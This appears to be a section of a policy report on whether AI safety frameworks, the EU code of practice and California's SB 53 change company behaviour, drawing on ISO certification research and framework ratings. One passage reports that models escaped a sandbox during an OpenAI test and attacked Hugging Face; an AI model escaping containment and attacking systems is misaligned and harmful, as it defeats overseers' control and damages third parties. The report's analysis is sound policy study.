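Employees may also be cautious about talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

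*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by the British research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These assessments would cover how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots are shorter and narrower, though the company plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027. For now, a company can end such an arrangement or change its terms. Illinois will limit that freedom in 2028 through its Act's rules on auditors' access and the publication of their results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

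## Whether standards of this kind change what organisations do

A company can sign a code or earn a certificate and carry on as before. A standard of this kind prevents harm only if the company adopts it, staff follow the rules the company writes under it, and those rules stop something that would otherwise have gone wrong. Anyone can check adoption from a public list. Checking whether staff follow the rules requires access to the company, and judging the effect on harm requires a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the standard. In the steel industry as well as in AI, researchers therefore know most about adoption and least about harm.

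### What ISO certificates changed

ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO 14001, on the environment, are the best-known standards that require organisations to write their own rules. Both have spread around the world. Castka and Corbett reviewed the research on whether the two standards improve performance and answered with a "heavily qualified" yes, finding stronger evidence for the quality standard than for the environmental one.

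That order is discouraging for AI safety. A firm gains from following its own quality procedures because making fewer faulty bolts helps it keep its customers. But much of the benefit of a cleaner factory goes to the neighbours, and much of the benefit of an AI company's precautions against a catastrophe would likewise go to people outside the company.

Castka and Corbett also warn that firms implement these standards unevenly. If half of certified firms change nothing and the other half cut their faults by 20%, a study that treats all certified firms alike will show an average improvement of 10%, which describes neither group.

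Boiral's *ISO 9000* draws on interviews with almost 50 people who had to make the quality standard work. Boiral interviewed them outside their workplaces, where they could presumably speak more freely, and sorted them into "quality enthusiasts", "dissidents" and "ceremonial integrators". The enthusiasts talked about the standard much as managers do in public. The other two groups did not share that view, and many people gave the system only superficial support. Boiral compares certification to a rite of passage. The interviews can't show how common ceremonial adoption is, but they show that an auditor can certify an organisation that has staff who don't believe in the procedures.

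Many of the older studies measured financial results. *A Review of the Impact of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certifications* (Aba and Badar, 2013) lists three studies that found an improvement, four that found no improvement and three that found a loss. In one of the last three, Martinez-Costa and Martinez-Lorente found considerably lower earnings and returns on assets in the three years after certification, along with higher operating costs. Managers' own opinions are more favourable. McAdam and McKeown found that more than half of companies thought ISO 9000 saved them money, although 75% of service firms said it cost them money.

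Profit indicates whether firms have their own reason to take a standard seriously, though it is a poor measure of safety. On this evidence, some firms have such a reason, but a regulator can't rely on firms having one.

### Careful firms and certified firms

Firms choose whether to seek a certificate, and well-run firms may be more likely to do so. Certified firms may therefore perform better even if certification has no effect. This problem, called selection bias, affects almost every study of voluntary standards.

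A hypothetical example compares two groups of factories by the average number of chemical leaks per factory in the year before the first group was certified and in the year after.

| | Leaks before | Leaks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Uncertified factories | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Leaks fell by the same amount at all the factories, certified or not, perhaps after the government hired a stricter inspector. A reader could wrongly conclude that certification halves leaks by comparing the two groups only in the second year, or that it cuts leaks by a third by following only the certified factories.

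Arbuckle found that firms' total assets and returns on assets changed significantly in the two years after certification. Aba and Badar criticise the study because it did not compare these firms with uncertified ones. The economy could have caused the change. Pantouvakis and Dimas compared certified and uncertified organisations among 18 European port authorities and found that the certified ports were more financially efficient. But if efficient ports were more likely to seek certification, the standard may not have made them efficient.

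Ignoring uncertified firms can also hide a benefit. In 2002 Corbett and three colleagues found that certification improved firms' financial performance relative to their competitors but brought no significant internal financial gain. One explanation is that certified firms held steady while their competitors lost ground, which a simple before-and-after study would have missed. (Charles Corbett is also co-author of the review with Castka, so the two are not fully independent.)

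Comparing the changes in both groups, as the table does, removes any constant difference between them. This method fails if the certified factories were about to improve anyway, for instance because a new manager applied for the certificate and replaced the old valves in the same month. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by finding firms that sought a certificate for reasons unrelated to how careful they were, such as suppliers to a carmaker that suddenly required one from all of them. Aba and Badar wanted more studies that included uncertified firms for comparison and covered a longer period, since much of the evidence covered only about three years.

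The Massachusetts survey of heavy users of toxic chemicals has a similar gap. Most facilities reported carrying out some of their planned projects, but the survey doesn't show how many would have done so without the law.

### Adoption by AI companies

Writing a safety framework has become normal among the leading AI companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that by late 2025, twelve signatories of the Seoul commitments had published one and six had not. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months, and claims some credit. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and the three companies faced much the same worries at the same time, but a published example plausibly made the next one easier to write.

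*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety section of the code's third draft with public documents from over a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the measures were feasible, and it weakens the complaint that the drafters invented burdens nobody had tried. It also means that a company that now complies with a measure may have been doing so before the code. The comparison sets a low bar, since a relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it resembles, and Stelling, Yang and colleagues say that such passages don't indicate legal compliance.

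American state laws have followed the same pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A legislature that copies what companies already do can expect high compliance but very little change, at least at first. Such a law may still matter later if it stops a company from abandoning a practice that has become inconvenient.

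### How reviewers rate the frameworks

The most detailed published rating of the frameworks is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, for SaferAI, a risk-management organisation. They took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company scores between 0 and 100% on each criterion, with 10% for a bare mention, 50% for moderately detailed coverage and 100% for exemplary coverage. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher initially scored three of the groups, a second scored governance, and two others checked everything.

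The twelve companies scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. All scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These marks are low, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues deliberately set a high standard to show how far AI companies are from industries with decades of experience. A fairer target is what the companies have already shown to be possible. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. In governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by borrowing familiar arrangements such as a risk officer or an internal audit. In risk analysis it would score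 only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do risk analysis well.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), whose lead researcher had helped to draft the EU code, reach a similar view of risk analysis in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, though they don't give marks. They compare five companies' frameworks with general risk-management standards such as ISO 31000 and the one for medical devices. The standards define risk in terms such as the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, accept a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do and seldom come with a justification. They also leave unclear how likely a disaster is at each level, so a reader can't tell whether a company's second-highest tier for hacking is as dangerous as its second-highest tier for biology.

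Ziosi and colleagues also found practices in the frameworks that general standards could adopt. Some companies run a quick test for early signs of a dangerous ability and start a deeper assessment if they find any. Some also invite outsiders to test their safeguards. Risk-management standards rarely include either practice.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each of six areas, then averaged the six area grades. The next table compares the index with the older ratings, which covered only documents.

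| Company | Framework rating, 2025 | Overall index score, 2026 (A = 4.0) | Index grade for frameworks | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | B− | Signed |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C | Signed |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | C− | Refused |
| Z.ai | No framework | 0.88 | D− | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | 0.87 | D− | Not signed |
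| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D | Signed safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 0.47 | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | No framework | 0.33 | F | Signed |

The five companies that signed at least the safety chapter average about 1.6 on the index, and the other four about 0.9. This difference should not be attributed to the code, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the code was drafted, which is the same selection bias as with the factories. The comparison is also partly circular, because signing the code is one of the 37 indicators.

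Changes in grades over time also give little evidence that the code has an effect. Eight of the nine companies had been graded in the previous edition, in December 2025. Four of their grades had since fallen, three had stayed the same, and the only one to rise was that of Meta, which had refused to sign the code. Some of the falls may be due to changes in the index, which had added indicators on safety incidents and military use and gained a new reviewer.

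Mistral is the oddest case because it signed the full code but has published no framework and has the lowest score of all. Without a published framework, outsiders can't check what signing changed. This doesn't prove a breach, since the safety chapter may not apply to Mistral's models, and a framework can go to the AI Office without being published in full.

### Good documents and bad conduct

Ratings of safety frameworks mostly assess what companies have written. A company with excellent safety practices but a short framework would score badly. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues acknowledge, a company could also score well for having a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Their method put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also considered safety research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

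The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to measuring what companies do, because it includes safety benchmark results, lawsuits and reported incidents. But the institute cannot verify most of what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The index also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

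Companies' records were often worse than their policies where reviewers could compare the two. Reviewers judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. They also found gaps between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the report that normally contains them.

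Testing also fell short of what the documents might lead a reader to expect. None of the nine companies had run a trial on its flagship model in the index to measure how much the model helped people cause harm. Linden, the imaginary company, uses this kind of trial for hacking. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use of the model, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI was criticised as a result of this disclosure, while the other companies avoided the same criticism because they had not disclosed this information.

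### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

A company can comply with its own rule by rewriting it when it becomes inconvenient. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside teams would test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" show qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also set numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for hacking, and the August version left the thresholds out.

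Google DeepMind's framework also became vaguer in places. An earlier version defined one threshold partly by whether a model could, for example, double the pace of AI progress seen between 2020 and 2024. The next version replaced that with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to test. But the index also credits Google DeepMind with adding coverage of manipulation, misaligned models and internal use.

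According to Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025 to exclude theft by insiders, ten days before releasing a model that would need to meet the standard. The official reason was that Anthropic had reconsidered the risk. Campos, who founded SaferAI and is one of the people behind its ratings, thought this was partly true but suspected that protecting against insiders had also proved harder than expected. Campos still preferred an open change to a quiet violation.

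A bigger change followed on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's promise to pause on its own. The original policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the company's main reason: catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, so one that stopped by itself would fall behind.

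This argument has some force, because the world might be no safer if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took its customers. But every developer can make the same argument, and several have. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Suppose two developers, Harrow and Linden, each promise to keep a limit only while the other keeps an equivalent one. If either slips, both can drop their limits without breaking their frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

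Some revisions must be improvements, because the first frameworks were guesses. Outsiders can judge a revision only if the company explains what it changed and why. Anthropic explained its changes at length for version 3.0, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording at xAI and Google DeepMind. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reasons for revisions, which makes weakening a framework more embarrassing but does not prevent it.

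### The first year of SB 53 and the EU code

California's law had an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and said OpenAI seemed not to have applied them.

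OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous on the point, and said it had no definitive test of that kind of autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought the text wasn't ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

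The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI remained unproven, but the dispute is informative whoever was right. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published a specific rule, and under SB 53 a violation could carry a penalty. But a company that drafts its own rules can leave them unclear and then offer its own interpretation after the release. Other companies might respond by writing more precise rules or by promising less.

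In December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its existing policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the existing policy rather than the new one because it was more comprehensive. If the law punishes a company for breaking one of its two documents, the company has good reason to keep them separate and is likely to make fewer ambitious promises in the one the law enforces.

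SB 53's limits also became clear that summer, when models escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report did not apply, because it covers incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes this kind of safety evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. It has since asked California to toughen the law it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The number of incidents reported under SB 53 would therefore be a poor measure of how often models escape.

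The EU code is harder to assess because much of what it produces goes only to the AI Office. In August 2025 Campos guessed that companies would have to meet about 75% of its commitments by mid-2026, and expected them to start describing concrete scenarios of harm and estimating how likely each was. The index, which covers almost exactly that period, found that five of the nine companies had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and America approached. This is the best sign so far that the rules had an effect. Thresholds were still rarely numerical, and genuinely independent reviews of safety tests were almost absent.

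Companies may have given the AI Office better thresholds than they gave the public. The reviewers also finished their work before August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to impose fines, so their findings show what companies did while fines were still a future risk.

Part of the code is hard to check even with full access. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the AI Act nor the code gives a procedure for deciding which methods count as "state of the art". They propose that a method should qualify if it is technically available, proportionate to its burden and open to independent scrutiny, and that the AI Office should formally assess this with help from its scientific panel.

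### From factories to AI companies

The older research had a large advantage over any study of AI companies because it could compare many more organisations. Suppose 1,000 certified factories each have a leak once every 20 years on average, and 1,000 similar uncertified factories each have one every ten years. In a single year, researchers would expect about 50 leaks in the first group and 100 in the second, a difference much too large to put down to chance.

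If each of nine AI companies independently had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a code halved that risk, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 64% with the code and 40% without it. Ten such years would therefore be only weak evidence that the code works, favouring that view by odds of 1.6 to one. There would also be no uncertified group to compare with the certified companies, because laws such as SB 53 and the AI Act cover most of the leading companies at once.

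The length of a study is also a problem. Critics of the ISO studies thought three years was too short, but Anthropic's policy went through five versions in less than two and a half years, according to the dates listed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It would be hard to tell which version a three-year study had evaluated.

Organisations of all kinds can satisfy an outside demand with documents while staff carry on much as before. Of the findings from other industries, this one applies best to AI companies, since nothing about them suggests they are exceptions. The size of the effects doesn't carry over, because a percentage measured in ports or factories isn't a useful guide to a company whose worst possible failure has never happened.

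Some differences favour AI. There are few frameworks for a regulator to read, and a few companies can change the practice of a whole industry. Castka and Corbett suggest that early decisions by a few major players can have an outsize influence on how a standard spreads, though little research covers the early stage.

There are also signs that frameworks have led to real safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the protections its policy required for more dangerous models, and it reports that some other companies have since built similar filters against help with biological weapons. Such safeguards cost money and occasionally annoy customers, so they are better evidence of changed behaviour than more policy text would be. Companies have also held back models they considered too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. It is hard to know how much of this they would have done anyway,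 since a company that helps someone build a weapon would face ruin with or without a framework.

The more sceptical view rests on which promises companies kept. They kept the ones that required them to write, test and filter, but loosened the promise to stop, which could have lost them their position. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this, because a firm without a large expected penalty will carry out the cheap parts of its plan and avoid the expensive ones. It also fits the weaker evidence for ISO 14001, where the firm pays and other people benefit.

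On balance, the record suggests that standards of this kind lead organisations to take cheap precautions but not expensive ones. The strongest evidence that they can also secure expensive precautions would be a company that kept a costly limit after its competitors had dropped theirs. The revised frameworks make that less likely, because several let a company relax its limits when competitors do.
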